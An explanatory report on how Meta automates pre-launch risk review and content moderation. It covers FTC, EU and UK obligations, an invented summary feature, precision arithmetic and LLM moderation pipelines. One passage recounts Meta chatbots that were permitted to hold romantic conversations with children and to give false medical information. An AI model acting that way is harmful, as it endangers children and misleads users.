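# Automated safety review and content moderation on large platforms, and the oversight that remains with people

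## What platforms review, and what people did before automation

Companies that run large online platforms make two kinds of safety check. In risk review, the company examines a new or changed product for privacy, safety, security and legal problems before launch. In content moderation, it decides whether users' posts or accounts break its rules, and it can enforce them by removing a post, adding a strike to the user's record or disabling the account. For years people did almost all risk review, and in moderation they made the decisions that depended on context. AI now does a large part of both. The best-documented company is Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and was called Facebook until 2021.

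Disappearing messages are one kind of product that goes through risk review. In *Our Privacy Progress and the Path Ahead* (2021), Michel Protti, the company's chief privacy officer for product, listed new ephemeral messaging options among the features that its privacy review had guided. A reviewer of such a feature has to ask whether a copy of a vanished message stays on the company's servers, for how long, who can access it, and whether the sender is told all this accurately. Because no one has used the feature yet, the reviewer has to judge the design and imagine how people might misuse it.

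A moderator reviews content that already exists. Suppose a user reports a photograph of an armed man waving the flag of the Islamic State. Bickert and Fishman (2017), in *Hard Questions*, used this example to explain why Facebook still needed people. The photograph might be propaganda or a recruiting appeal, or it might illustrate a news story. The moderator has to work out which from the context, then leave the photograph up, take it down or escalate the case to someone with more authority.

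### Who reviewed products

Until 2025, risk assessors had to approve every product update before it reached Meta's billions of users, according to *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025), a report for the US broadcaster NPR based on internal documents and accounts from current and former employees. The assessors asked whether an update, such as a change to how users share content, could violate users' privacy, harm minors or help spread misleading and toxic content. In 2025 Meta began to automate much of this process, though the company disputes NPR's account of how much of the decision-making it automated, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

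Meta could not simply have dropped the reviews. Allyn and Bond trace them to a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and the FTC's *Order Modifying Prior Decision and Order* (2020) details the duty. Before Meta introduces any new or modified product, service or practice, it must assess the risks to users' information, the safeguards against those risks, and whether users get sufficient notice and, where necessary, a chance to consent. It must record the outcome, such as approval, conditional approval or rejection. For projects with a material risk, such as products for minors, it must write a longer statement that also lists the known safeguards it chose not to adopt, with the reason for each. The duty covers only personal information, though Meta's assessors also considered wider risks such as the spread of falsehoods. The clause on privacy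 review sets out what a review must cover but does not specify that a person must do it.

According to an older account from Meta, a team with backgrounds in law, policy, product, engineering and security evaluated each project and decided what had to change before launch. The process relied on disagreement within the team to send cases to senior people, first in a central leadership review and then, if necessary, to the chief executive. A technical check before launch verified that the engineers had made the agreed changes.

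Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, recalled that experts at Meta used to spend hours gathering information and filling in standard forms just to start a review. The company conducts tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year, and its *Privacy progress update* gives an average of 1,800 products, features and data practices reviewed a month. Protti was arguing for automation, but the complaint about forms is plausible. Neither Protti's posts nor the NPR report gives the number of launches that reviewers stopped or changed, which would be the natural measure of what human review caught.

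### Who moderated posts

Moderation began with few people and loose rules. Dave Willner, interviewed in *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), joined a team of 12 at Facebook around 2009 that worked from a single page of instructions. He expanded that page into a 15,000-word document, which remains the basis of Facebook's published Community Standards. The rules were meant to be concrete enough for people without legal training to apply consistently.

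In 2010, Facebook's in-house team could no longer keep up with user reports, and the company turned to outside contractors. It had about 1,000 moderators in 2013, 4,500 in 2016 and 15,000 by 2020, when the great majority worked for contractors. Google had about 10,000 people checking YouTube and its other products, and Twitter had about 1,500. By 2020, users and automated systems were reporting more than three million items a day on Facebook alone. If all 15,000 moderators had worked every day and shared those items equally, each would have had about 200 a day to review.

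Contract moderators worked through queues of such items and escalated harder cases. According to Type Investigations (2016), an early YouTube employee, Mora-Blanco, handled all escalations, working between the front line and the people responsible for content policy. At Facebook, supervisors took the escalated cases and rechecked random samples of front-line decisions, with lawyers and policy staff at headquarters above them. Some subjects had specialist teams. Bickert and Fishman counted more than 150 people at Facebook in 2017 whose main job was countering terrorism, including academics, former prosecutors and former law enforcement agents. Vice reported that the policy team that set the rules included lawyers, public relations staff and crisis managers.

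Mark Zuckerberg conceded in 2018 that Facebook's human moderators made the wrong call in more than one case out of ten. Barrett calculated that this would mean 300,000 errors a day if they reviewed three million posts daily. A fair comparison has to measure AI against that record rather than an ideal moderator with unlimited time.

### What software already did, and what LLMs added

Moderation had long been partly automatic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, lists spam filters, keyword blacklists and hash matching among the older tools. Hash matching reduces a known image or video to a short signature and compares the signature of each new upload with a stored list. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* dates the main systems. YouTube announced Content ID, which looks for copyrighted material, in 2007. Microsoft and the computer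 scientist Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which detects images of child sexual abuse, in 2009. Several large companies announced a shared database of terrorist content in 2016. Matching is dependable because it involves no judgment about meaning, but for the same reason it finds only copies of what somebody has already identified.

A classifier, a model trained on examples that people have labeled, can deal with new material. It scores each piece of content for one kind of violation, such as nudity or hate speech. When Bickert and Fishman first wrote publicly about Facebook's use of AI against terrorist content in 2017, the company was still experimenting with text classifiers, which it trained on posts it had already removed for supporting the Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Three years later, it relied on classifier scores for much of the process. King and Gotimer (2020) explained in *How We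 Review Content* that the system could remove a post by itself when a violation was nearly certain. It ranked less certain cases for human review by severity, how fast the post was spreading and the likelihood of a violation.

According to Facebook (2021), the share of removed hate speech that its systems found before any user reported it rose from 23.6% to over 97%. The company noted that this figure is limited because it covers only removed posts, and so excludes hate speech that nobody found.

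The pandemic was an early test of moderation with fewer people. In March 2020 Facebook, YouTube and Twitter sent moderators home and relied more heavily on software, and all three warned that the software would remove some posts wrongly. Barrett describes a Facebook system that was meant to stop profiteering from the virus but flagged posts by volunteers making protective masks for doctors and nurses.

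Large language models (LLMs) are general models that can apply a written policy to a post and explain the result. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with older classifiers, which need thousands of hand-labeled examples and often miss sarcasm or coded language. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the newer systems also expand coverage from about 80 languages to those spoken by 98% of people online.

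### Precision, recall and prevalence

The same three measures describe how well any moderation system works. Precision is the share of flagged items that break the rules. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system flags. Prevalence is the share of all content that breaks the rules, or the share of all views that go to such content.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 posts break the rules, a prevalence of 0.1%. A system catches 90% of those posts (its recall) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest.

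| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts that break the rules | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Innocent posts | 999 | 998,001 | 999,000 |
| All posts | 1,899 | 998,101 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is 900 divided by 1,899, or about 47%. More than half of the flags fall on innocent posts, even though the system wrongly flags only one innocent post in a thousand. Innocent posts are so much more numerous that a tiny error rate among them produces as many flags as nearly all the real violations put together. In general:

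precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + wrong-flag rate × (1 − prevalence))

If 10,000 of the million posts broke the rules instead of 1,000, the same system would make 9,000 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, and its precision would be about 90%. Precision measured on a test set with a high share of violations can therefore be a poor guide to performance on everyday posts. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure, because a system that never flagged anything would judge 99.90% of posts correctly, compared with 99.89% for the system in the table.

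If moderators review every flagged post and clear the innocent ones, the 999 wrong flags mostly waste their time. If the system removes flagged posts automatically, it takes down 999 posts that should have stayed up.

Meta estimates prevalence by having people review and label a sample of views, where a view is one appearance of content on a user's screen. A post with a million views is therefore a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post with one view (Facebook, 2019). The estimate reflects what users saw, which can differ considerably from what they posted.

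### Six places to catch a failure

Facebook said in 2019 that harmful content reaches users because the company finds it too late, takes too long to review it, judges it wrongly or never learns of it. Platforms also fail when they wrongly remove innocent posts or design products that invite harm. A company, its users or an outsider can catch these failures at six places.

Pre-launch risk review can catch a bad design before it hurts anyone. When a user posts something, hash matching and classifiers can stop a violation before other users see it. User reports can later catch what the software missed, but only if someone who sees the post objects to it, which is unlikely in a closed group whose members all approve. An appeal, in which a user asks the company to reconsider an enforcement decision, can reverse a mistake, but only if the user finds out about the decision and bothers to contest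 it.

An audit sample is a set of automated decisions that people check afterwards to estimate the error rate, whether or not anyone has complained. The choice of decisions determines which errors they can find. A sample of removed posts gives an estimate of precision. To estimate recall, auditors also need posts that the system left alone, and they need a great many because violations are rare. In the example above, the 998,101 unflagged posts contain only 100 violations. Meta's samples of views can also turn up violations that no system or user had flagged. People have labeled those samples, but according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, the company is now using AI to help measure prevalence too.

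Outside bodies also review what platforms do. Under the FTC order, an independent assessor examines Meta's privacy program every two years for twenty years and may not rely primarily on management's word. In the European Union, users can take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024*, accepts appeals about decisions by Facebook, YouTube and TikTok.

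Meta also has an Oversight Board, an independent panel of human rights experts that examines selected moderation cases. The board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) describes an early case about an Instagram picture on the symptoms of breast cancer. A nudity classifier had removed the picture, although Meta's rules allow such pictures for medical purposes and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared at the top in Portuguese. The board advised Meta to improve how its software handles text in images, and Meta changed the system in July 2021. Over 30 days in early 2023, the change helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

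## How a product change gets an automated risk review

Under Meta's old process, a product change waited until risk assessors approved it. In the spring of 2025, Meta began to introduce a process that automates most of these reviews. Allyn and Bond saw an internal slide that describes the steps. A product team completes a questionnaire about its project and usually receives an "instant decision", which lists areas of risk and the requirements the project must meet. Before launch, the team itself verifies that it has met them. People review the project if it involves new risks or if the team wants more feedback. Meta told NPR that it also audits the automated decisions on projects that no person has assessed.

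In an account of its privacy program that mostly covers 2024, Meta already mentions a framework for product decisions that let it automate parts of the review by drawing on past reviews of similar projects. By March 2026, according to Protti, AI was also pre-filling key documents, showing which requirements applied to a project and scanning proposals for problems while engineers were still writing the code.

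### One feature, step by step

An invented example shows what each step can catch. Suppose a team at Meta builds a group chat feature called Catch-up, which uses an AI model to write a short summary of the messages someone missed during a day away. The team has overlooked two problems. First, Catch-up stores each summary for 30 days to save computing costs, so it can keep a paraphrase of a message that the sender set to disappear after an hour. Second, when teenagers in a chat have spent the day mocking a classmate, Catch-up repeats the mockery in a neutral voice, as if it were news: "Everyone agrees that Sam lied." Storing the summaries breaks an ordinary rule about deletion, but the company has no rule about repeating insults because no earlier feature did it.

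The team starts with the questionnaire. Suppose one question is whether the feature keeps copies of users' messages. An engineer thinking of the original messages answers no. If AI pre-fills the form from a design document with the same mistake, it copies the error, and a busy engineer may well leave it. Filling in the form by hand was slow, but it made somebody think about where the data went. The insults do not come up. A broad question about possible misuse might have prompted the team to think of them, but if it had already thought of them, it would probably have changed the design.

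A system then compares the answers with written requirements. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, told the IAPP that staff worked out which parts of their decisions they could write down in advance, then had a system apply those parts so that nobody had to remember them. His example was a set of data deletion rules written by people. Such a rule might require Catch-up to delete every copy of a message when the original disappears. The rule is good, but the system does not apply it because, according to the form, there are no copies.

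The instant decision sets two sensible conditions: users must see a notice that AI reads the chat, and they must be able to turn the feature off. The team builds the notice and the setting, and truthfully confirms that it has done so. The technical check before launch, which Meta has automated, then looks for both. Nobody agreed to delete the summaries, so the check doesn't test whether the code deletes them.

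Other software might still find the stored summaries. Meta's engineers describe a system that classifies the company's data stores so that other tools can limit how long Meta keeps the data, who has access to it and for what purpose. LLMs interpret new or ambiguous stores, and the engineers turn the results into fixed rules that people review. If the system classified the summaries as message content, Meta could delete them on time whatever the team had written on its form. Automation has an advantage here over a questionnaire, and over a human reviewer who reads only the questionnaire, because the software examines the data itself. It would not help with the insults, because in that case the data is where it should be.

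A person with experience of bullying among teenagers might well spot the insults within minutes. But such a person sees Catch-up only if the team asks for a manual review or something marks the project as novel. According to Sherman, people handle the issues that the automated review flags and any areas that the automation does not address. Catch-up may not seem to fall into either category. Other products already summarize text, so a search for similar past projects would find many, and their rules would seem to fit. Somebody has to notice that this app does something new that matters, which is to repeat what teenagers write about one another. The team could ask for a review anyway, but it believes it has met every requirement, and asking would delay the launch.

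Auditors may select the decision on Catch-up for review some weeks later. If they compare it with the form, they will find it correct, because the system applied the right rules to the answers it received. They would have to examine the code or the data to discover the stored summaries, and try the feature in a realistic chat or read complaints from people already affected to discover the insults. Neither Sherman nor Protti explained how thorough the audits are or how many decisions they cover, and a small sample can easily miss a rare error.

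The old process might have missed both problems too, since reviewers relied partly on what the product team told them. But several specialists looked at the same project, and if they disagreed about the risk, the case went to senior staff. A system that gives a single instant answer produces no such disagreement, so Meta needs another way to recognize doubtful cases.

### Who decides: the documents and Meta's replies

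Meta disputes that AI decides what is safe to launch. Sherman told the IAPP that NPR had mischaracterized the changes, and Protti's March 2026 post gives a later version of the company's position.

| | Internal documents seen by Allyn and Bond, May 2025 | Sherman to the IAPP, after the NPR report | Protti, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of AI | An AI-driven system gives most projects an instant decision | AI makes no risk decisions; a system automates rules that people wrote | AI does a first pass in most cases, and experts double-check |
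| Extent | Up to 90% of risk assessments | Matters that need no "nuanced discussion" | Manual work is the fallback and no longer the default |
| Areas | Possibly AI safety, youth risk, violent content and falsehoods | At first privacy, AI governance, youth protection, safety and security | Privacy, safety and security |
| Work for people | New risks, and projects whose teams ask for a review | Flagged issues, and areas that the automation does not address | Novel and high-impact cases, and continuing oversight |

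Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a decision. People may have written the rule that Meta must delete every copy of a disappearing message, but somebody or something still has to decide whether a stored summary is a copy, and that determines how the rule applies to Catch-up. If software decides this and no person checks the answer before launch, then software has made the decision that matters for this product. Sherman's claim that AI makes no risk decisions is plausible as a description of how Meta sets its rules, but it would be true of individual launches only if applying the rules took no judgment or if a person checked each result.

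In Sherman's example of the deletion rules, the new product went through the automated rules and then a final human review. But according to the slide NPR saw, manual review is no longer the default and the product team usually makes the decision. Perhaps Sherman was describing one route among several. If Sherman meant that every product still gets a final human review, the two accounts contradict each other.

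They are closer on which subjects the system covers. Meta told NPR that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", which seems to conflict with documents about AI safety and risks to young people. Yet Sherman confirmed that the new process would cover youth protection and AI governance from the start. Both statements can be true if Meta automates only the low-risk decisions within a sensitive area. For instance, a new button color on teenagers' accounts doesn't need review by a panel of experts. But someone has to class a change as low-risk before anyone has examined it closely, and Catch-up would probably be classed that way.

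Protti's 2026 wording can also be read in different ways. If experts double-check the AI's first pass on every project before launch, people still review everything, only faster. If they check a sample afterwards, most launches go ahead on the automated result. The second reading fits better with the statement that manual work is now the fallback. It also fits better with what Meta's staff were told in October 2025, that AI reviews low-risk updates and people audit them later.

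The 90% figure also came from inside Meta, in an internal post from March 2025. Protti wrote of automating reviews and giving product teams more say in that share of cases. This was a plan, and Meta's later statements do not give the share it reached. Meta's account of its 2024 program gives an average of 1,400 privacy reviews a month. If 90% of those were automated, people would handle 140 a month. Experts could study that many projects with some care, but the system would have to send them the right ones. In its accounts, Meta does not say how many projects the system sends to people, how often people overturn its decisions, or whether the AI that pre-fills a form also helps to judge the answers.

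### The cuts of October 2025

On October 23, 2025, Meta told employees in its risk organization that it was eliminating jobs there. Shibu (2025), in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*, relayed a Business Insider report on Protti's memo about the cuts. Protti wrote that Meta had moved from individual manual reviews to a more consistent, automated process and no longer needed as many roles in some areas. Protti added that the remaining staff could concentrate on complex and high-impact work, but did not say how many jobs were being cut. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push*, which drew on the New York Times, reported that more than 100 people lost their jobs and that most of them had reviewed projects for privacy and integrity risks.

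Meta has said that more than 3,000 people across the company work mainly on privacy, so a cut of 100 would be about 3% of them. But many of those people build tools, give legal advice or run training, so the cut must have been proportionally larger among the staff who reviewed launches. Meta has not published how many of those reviewers there were.

It is also unclear how much AI contributed to the cuts. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams*, by a writer on corporate compliance, points out that the quoted parts of the memo mention automated processes but never AI. Meta had hired heavily in the early 2020s, and it might have needed fewer compliance staff anyway if that work was finally in order. The Week mentions another possible motive, citing reports that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development. If those reports are right,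 the company saw reviewers' ability to hold up a launch as a drawback, while critics of the new process valued it.

The cuts are more serious under the new system than they look from the number alone. Automation removes routine work, but reviewers must now also write the rules, check the system's first pass, audit its past decisions and recognize unusual cases. Even if Meta needs fewer people to fill in forms, it can still have too few for this work, which requires people who have seen many launches go wrong.

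### The case for automation and the objections to it

Scale is the obvious argument for automating. Besides the number of reviews, Protti points to the hundreds of data protection laws around the world, which keep changing. No reviewer can remember them all, but software can check a project against every one. When a law changes, the software can also search for existing products that need an update.

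Another advantage of a fixed rule is that it gives the same result for the same answers, while two tired reviewers may treat the same feature differently. But a mistake in the rule affects every project the rule applies to.

Earlier warnings may be even more useful. By the time of a review just before launch, the team has built the feature and wants to release it, so any change is harder to make. If software flags a problem while engineers are still writing the code, they can fix it with less work and less argument. If a scan of Catch-up's design had flagged the 30-day storage period in its first week, the team would probably have shortened it without complaint.

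Protti wrote that the AI-based program brought dramatically better outcomes, but gave no error rates from before or after the change. The claim that it made reviews faster is easy to believe. Meta could collect the evidence needed to support the claim that it also made them more accurate, but has not published any.

*Automating Technical Privacy Reviews Using LLMs*, a 2024 conference talk, covered two other companies that have automated parts of this work, the ride-hailing company Uber and the mapping company Here Technologies. At companies of this kind, thousands of developers can overwhelm a small team of privacy engineers, so both firms used automation to help identify which projects need a review. Sending harmless projects to the engineers wastes their time, while letting a risky project skip review may harm users. Precision and recall measure the same two kinds of error in moderation.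 According to the talk's description, poor or incomplete documentation can also lead a company to overlook serious privacy problems, as the faulty form did with Catch-up.

In the talk *From Legalese to Logic*, Meta engineers Kirti and Shivalingaiah (2026) presented a workflow in which an LLM helps engineers break a written privacy requirement into tasks, trace which data it affects, and choose where in the code to enforce it. They said that doing this by hand is slow and error-prone, and they set out to show both where automation had helped and where human judgment had remained essential. Because the workflow starts from an already written requirement, it is more relevant to problems like the stored summaries than to problems like the insults.

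Katie Harbath, who spent a decade in public policy at Facebook, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will have to use more AI, because people can do only so much in a given time. She added that people need to check such systems. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, also saw room to streamline the reviews, but thought their quality would suffer if the company automated too much.

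Krieger's main objection was about incentives. Most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts, and Meta judges their teams partly on how quickly they launch. In Krieger's experience, some earlier self-assessments had become box-checking exercises that missed significant risks. Meta partly answers this in its account of its privacy program, where it says privacy is a core part of how it evaluates engineering teams. But those teams can still feel more pressure to launch quickly. Under the new process, the people who want to launch fill in the form, confirm that they have met the conditions and usually decide whether to ask for a manual review. This can go wrong even if everyone on the Catch-up team is honest, because the convenient answer at each step may also be the one that occurs to them.

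Former and current employees who spoke to NPR anonymously raised related concerns. A former executive expected more launches with less rigorous scrutiny, and therefore more harm. Another former employee thought the speed self-defeating, because outsiders examine every new Meta product and regularly find problems that the company should have taken more seriously. An employee close to the review process called the change irresponsible and said reviewers give a human view of how things can go wrong. Some of these people had jobs or former colleagues to defend, and the new process was only weeks old when they spoke. They knew the work, but they were making predictions, and none of them named a launch that the automated review had got wrong.

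The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, went further and argued that AI is unfit for the task. Writing for EPIC in *Does Meta Care About User Safety?*, Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji (2025) said that a risk assessment must consider who will use a product, in what social setting, and how they might use it in ways the designers never intended. They argued that AI only reproduces patterns from its training, so it cannot find new risks, and that a model trained on Meta's past approvals would learn to approve the same kinds of product again.

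Meta's statement that it automates reviews by drawing on earlier ones gives some support to the argument about past approvals. If reviewers wrongly approved a type of feature ten times, a system that looks for precedents will find ten for approving it again. The argument that AI cannot find new risks at all is too sweeping, because an LLM asked to imagine how teenagers might misuse Catch-up could well come up with the insults. Whether it does depends on how Meta uses it. A system that only matches forms to rules will never raise a risk that is missing from both. One told to search for misuse might raise several risks that a hurried reviewer would overlook, along with many false alarms.

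### What people approved

Human review does not have a good record either, which weakens these objections. In the best-known recent example, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document in August 2025 that set out what the company's AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to engage children in "romantic or sensual" conversations, produce false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji recount that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta announced interim changes to protect children later that month. The Molly Rose Foundation's *Meta’s AI products and compliance with the Online Safety Act* (2025), a letter from a British charity to the regulator Ofcom, described a familiar pattern in which Meta makes a product safer only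 after journalists and politicians have complained.

Approving content rules is not quite the same as reviewing a launch, but it involves the same professions. The people who approved these rules had the backgrounds that are supposed to make human review better than automated review. An automated review would have done no better, and perhaps worse, because if the approved rules permit romantic conversations with children, a chatbot that has them meets the written requirements. A human reviewer can at least object that the requirement is wrong.

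According to other reporting that Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji cite, staff argued before launch against giving minors access to chatbots capable of romantic role-play, and Mark Zuckerberg largely ignored them. More reviewers or better software would not have helped without the power to stop a launch that Zuckerberg wanted. This case weakens the claim that automation is what endangers users. It also gives some support to EPIC's worry that replacing reviewers removes people who might push back or become whistleblowers.

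The older record is also mixed. In 2019 the US government accused Facebook of breaking its 2012 privacy agreement, in part by failing to maintain a privacy program reasonably designed to address the risks. According to the FTC's later order, the complaint also alleged that the company had misrepresented how it would use phone numbers people had provided for account security.

Messenger Kids, Facebook's app for children under 13, had a kind of failure that design reviewers are unlikely to catch. Facebook promised that children could talk only to contacts their parents had approved. The FTC states in proposed findings that, between December 2017 and July 2019, coding errors let children join group chats and video calls with unapproved people. The design was sound, but catching the errors required testing the code, which automated systems can do far more often than people can.

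The stricter privacy program that followed in 2020 also had a hard start. Protiviti, a consulting firm, carried out the first independent assessment, which covered the program's first six months. MLex's *Facebook's comprehensive privacy improvements after US FTC order had gaps and weaknesses* quotes its conclusion that "substantial additional work" was necessary, although Protti, in a letter to the FTC, emphasized the assessor's view that the order had been a watershed for the company. It would be unfair to judge the mature program of 2024 by its first six months, but Meta was repairing its human review process for much of the time it was in use.

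These cases show what got through review, but not how often reviewers stopped something harmful, because the news doesn't cover features that never launched and Meta has not published a count. In a simple and fair test, people could review a random sample of projects without seeing the automated decision, and Meta could then compare both sets of results with what happened after launch. Meta has the projects and experts to do this.

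### What the law requires before launch

The FTC's 2020 order places the most detailed legal duty on Meta's reviews. Its clause on privacy review does not require a person to do the work, and another clause requires the company to adjust its privacy program in light of "new or more efficient technological or operational methods" of controlling risk. Automating a review is therefore not in itself a breach, but failing to assess the risks properly would be.

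Catch-up would probably need the longer written statement that the order requires for projects with a material risk, because these include changes that materially alter how Meta collects, uses or shares personal information. The statement must describe how long Meta will keep the information, so someone would have to write down, correctly or not, what happens to the summaries. Every quarter, Meta's compliance officers must send all such statements to the chief executive and the independent assessor, with a list of every privacy decision. However much of the review Meta automates, Zuckerberg must also certify that the company complies with the order, which, according to an FTC fact sheet, exposes him personally to civil and criminal penalties.

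The assessor is the outsider best placed to find out how well the automated process works. Every two years, it must judge how effective the privacy program is, identify gaps, and describe the sampling, testing and interviews behind its findings. If Meta changes a safeguard partway through the period, the assessor must evaluate the new version for the time it was in use. It cannot withhold documents from the FTC as confidential. The order covers only personal information, though, so an assessor could fault Meta for the stored summaries but would have no clear reason to look at the insults.

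In 2023 the FTC proposed tightening these terms, partly because of the errors in Messenger Kids. According to FindKnowDo's *FTC Proposes Placing Tougher Restrictions on Facebook Collection of Data on Minors*, one change would stop Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy program complied fully and had no material gaps. A serious weakness in the automated review could then delay every launch.

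Meta went to court, arguing that the FTC could not rewrite the settlement by itself. Judge Timothy Kelly, who had approved the settlement, first ruled that he had not retained jurisdiction over Meta's agreement with the agency, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. An appeals court reversed that ruling in May 2025 (MLex, *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived*, 2025). Meta then renewed its request to halt the FTC's proceedings, and in April 2026 the government asked the court to refuse, arguing that the law lets the agency modify its own orders, according to MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening* (2026). The two sides were still arguing over jurisdiction on November 12, 2026, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of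 FTC Settlement*. The 2020 terms apply while the dispute continues.

A newer US settlement covers some of what the FTC order leaves out. In August 2026 a federal judge approved a consent decree between Meta and 29 states over harms to children and teenagers. The law firm Hunton's summary, *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms* (2026), lists ten years of measures such as age checks, default time limits and tools for parents, with an independent auditor to evaluate them. It does not list a review of new features before launch. The auditor would check, for example, that teenagers' time limits worked, but would not necessarily examine Catch-up.

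European Union law covers more subjects than the FTC order but applies to fewer changes. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, and also before they deploy a function that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harmful effects on fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. Insults among teenagers fall within these risks, but Catch-up would need its own assessment only if its likely impact were critical, and the company makes that judgment first. Meta's European users may get more human attention than others, because decisions and oversight for the EU will stay with the company's headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement that Allyn and Bond saw. That does not necessarily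 mean people there will review each change by hand.

The United Kingdom sets a lower threshold. Under sections 9 and 11 of the Online Safety Act, a platform must make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, of the risks to children. Before making any significant change to the service's design or operation, it must also assess that change. Companies must keep a record for each service, according to *Risk Assessment under the UK Online Safety Act* (Fukuoka, 2025), a presentation by an Ofcom official. They still have much discretion over which changes count as "significant". Meta could argue, for example, that a summary tool is a minor convenience, and a regulator could reply that it changes what every teenager in a chat sees.

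British campaigners saw the NPR report as a test of that duty. On June 6, 2025, a week after it appeared, they sent Ofcom a letter, the Molly Rose Foundation's *Risk assessment processes and the Online Safety Act* (2025), urging the regulator to declare that assessments produced largely by automation would not normally count as suitable and sufficient. The foundation's *Charities speak out against Meta’s plans to automate risk assessments* describes the 24 signatories as organizations and online safety experts, and calls on Ofcom to say that Meta's plan is incompatible with the Act. The letter treated the 90% as a share of Meta's risk assessments in general. The documents NPR described covered internal reviews of product changes, and Meta might prepare its formal assessments for Ofcom differently. The two overlap whenever a product change is significant enough to need its own formal assessment.

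Ofcom's later actions concerned the quality of assessments and its own access to them, and did not answer the campaigners' question. The Molly Rose Foundation's *The Online Safety Act* (December 2025) reported that Ofcom's analysis had found "notable issues" in many of the companies' first assessments. The charity complained that Ofcom had failed to respond effectively, and that no social media platform had rated itself high-risk for content about suicide, self-harm and depression. Companies can play down their risks with or without AI, so that complaint is not evidence against AI in particular.

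Ofcom does not automatically see what companies write either. In February 2026, replying to a request for Meta's assessments, it explained that a company must complete a children's risk assessment but has to submit it only if the regulator formally asks. Two months later, Ofcom sent legally binding notices to more than 40 of the largest and riskiest sites and apps, requesting more than 70 assessments (Ofcom, 2026). The regulator can therefore compare what a person or an AI model wrote about a risk on a company's behalf with what users later experienced.

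## How an AI model decides whether a post breaks the rules

Suppose a teacher finds a racist slur painted on a wall at her school. She posts a photo of it with the words "This was on our wall this morning. Our students deserve better." The platform's rules ban the slur but let people quote it to condemn it. Almost anyone who read the post would see that the exception applies. An automated system may need three stages to reach the same answer, and it can make a mistake at each one.

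### The teacher's post, stage by stage

The system first compares the photograph with material that the platform has already banned. TikTok also uses audio detection to find recordings that resemble earlier violations, and image models to recognize the emblems of hate groups, according to Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes first transparency report on EU hate speech removal*. If the teacher took the photograph herself, nothing matches and the post goes on to the next check. But the vandal might have posted a picture of the wall the night before, and the platform might have removed it and stored its signature. If the teacher then reposted that picture with her own caption, the system would find a match and could remove her post whatever the caption said.

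Next, one classifier reads the painted word in the picture, and a hate speech classifier gives the post a score of, say, 0.8 out of 1. The slur raises the score a lot and the caption lowers it only a little, because most posts with that word in the training data were attacks. On this platform, 0.8 is too high to ignore and too low for automatic removal. A few years ago the post would have gone to a moderator, but now it may go to an LLM instead.

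*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers at Meta set up this stage. Their prompt contains an instruction, the text of the policy and the content, along with the account's name, self-description, country, follower count and some of its recent posts. The model must work through the policy step by step before giving a final answer in a fixed format. For the teacher's post, it might first establish that the picture contains a banned slur, then that the caption criticizes whoever painted it, and conclude that the exception applies. The model returns a label, its reasoning and a probability that the post breaks the rules. The system compares that probability with a threshold to decide what happens next.

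The account's recent posts can change the answer. If the account had spent the week approvingly sharing pictures of similar graffiti, "Our students deserve better" would probably be sarcastic. An LLM can weigh such clues together. Meta says that in early tests, its newer systems detected a website posing as a popular sporting goods store. The site used the store's real logo, but its prices were unusually low and its web address looked suspicious.

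On a real platform, it can be hard to tell which stage produced a result. *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an Arabic-language article from عرب 48, reports that Meta employees described the company's moderation system to the Guardian in November 2026. They said it combines LLMs with older filtering and classification algorithms, and that its workings are obscure even to staff. One employee said that thousands of constantly changing factors affect how the system ranks and classifies posts. If the teacher's post disappeared, someone at the company might have to look through stored signatures, several scores and a written judgment to find out why.

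### Why the cheap models come first

An LLM could in principle judge every post by itself. The main obstacle is cost. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025), a paper about a much smaller moderation model, reports that a call to a large general model such as GPT-4o often costs cents. On a platform with a billion posts a day, one cent per post would cost $10 million a day. If classifiers cleared 99% of the posts first, the LLM would cost $100,000 a day. Platforms earn very little from the average post, and *CoPE* adds that moderation teams rarely get first choice of a company's hardware.

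To stop a post before anyone sees it, the system has to respond within about 100 milliseconds, according to Chakrabarti and colleagues. A model that writes a few hundred words of reasoning takes much longer. Kath and colleagues therefore describe LLMs as specialists for sarcasm, cultural nuance and complicated harassment, with small, fast models checking posts first.

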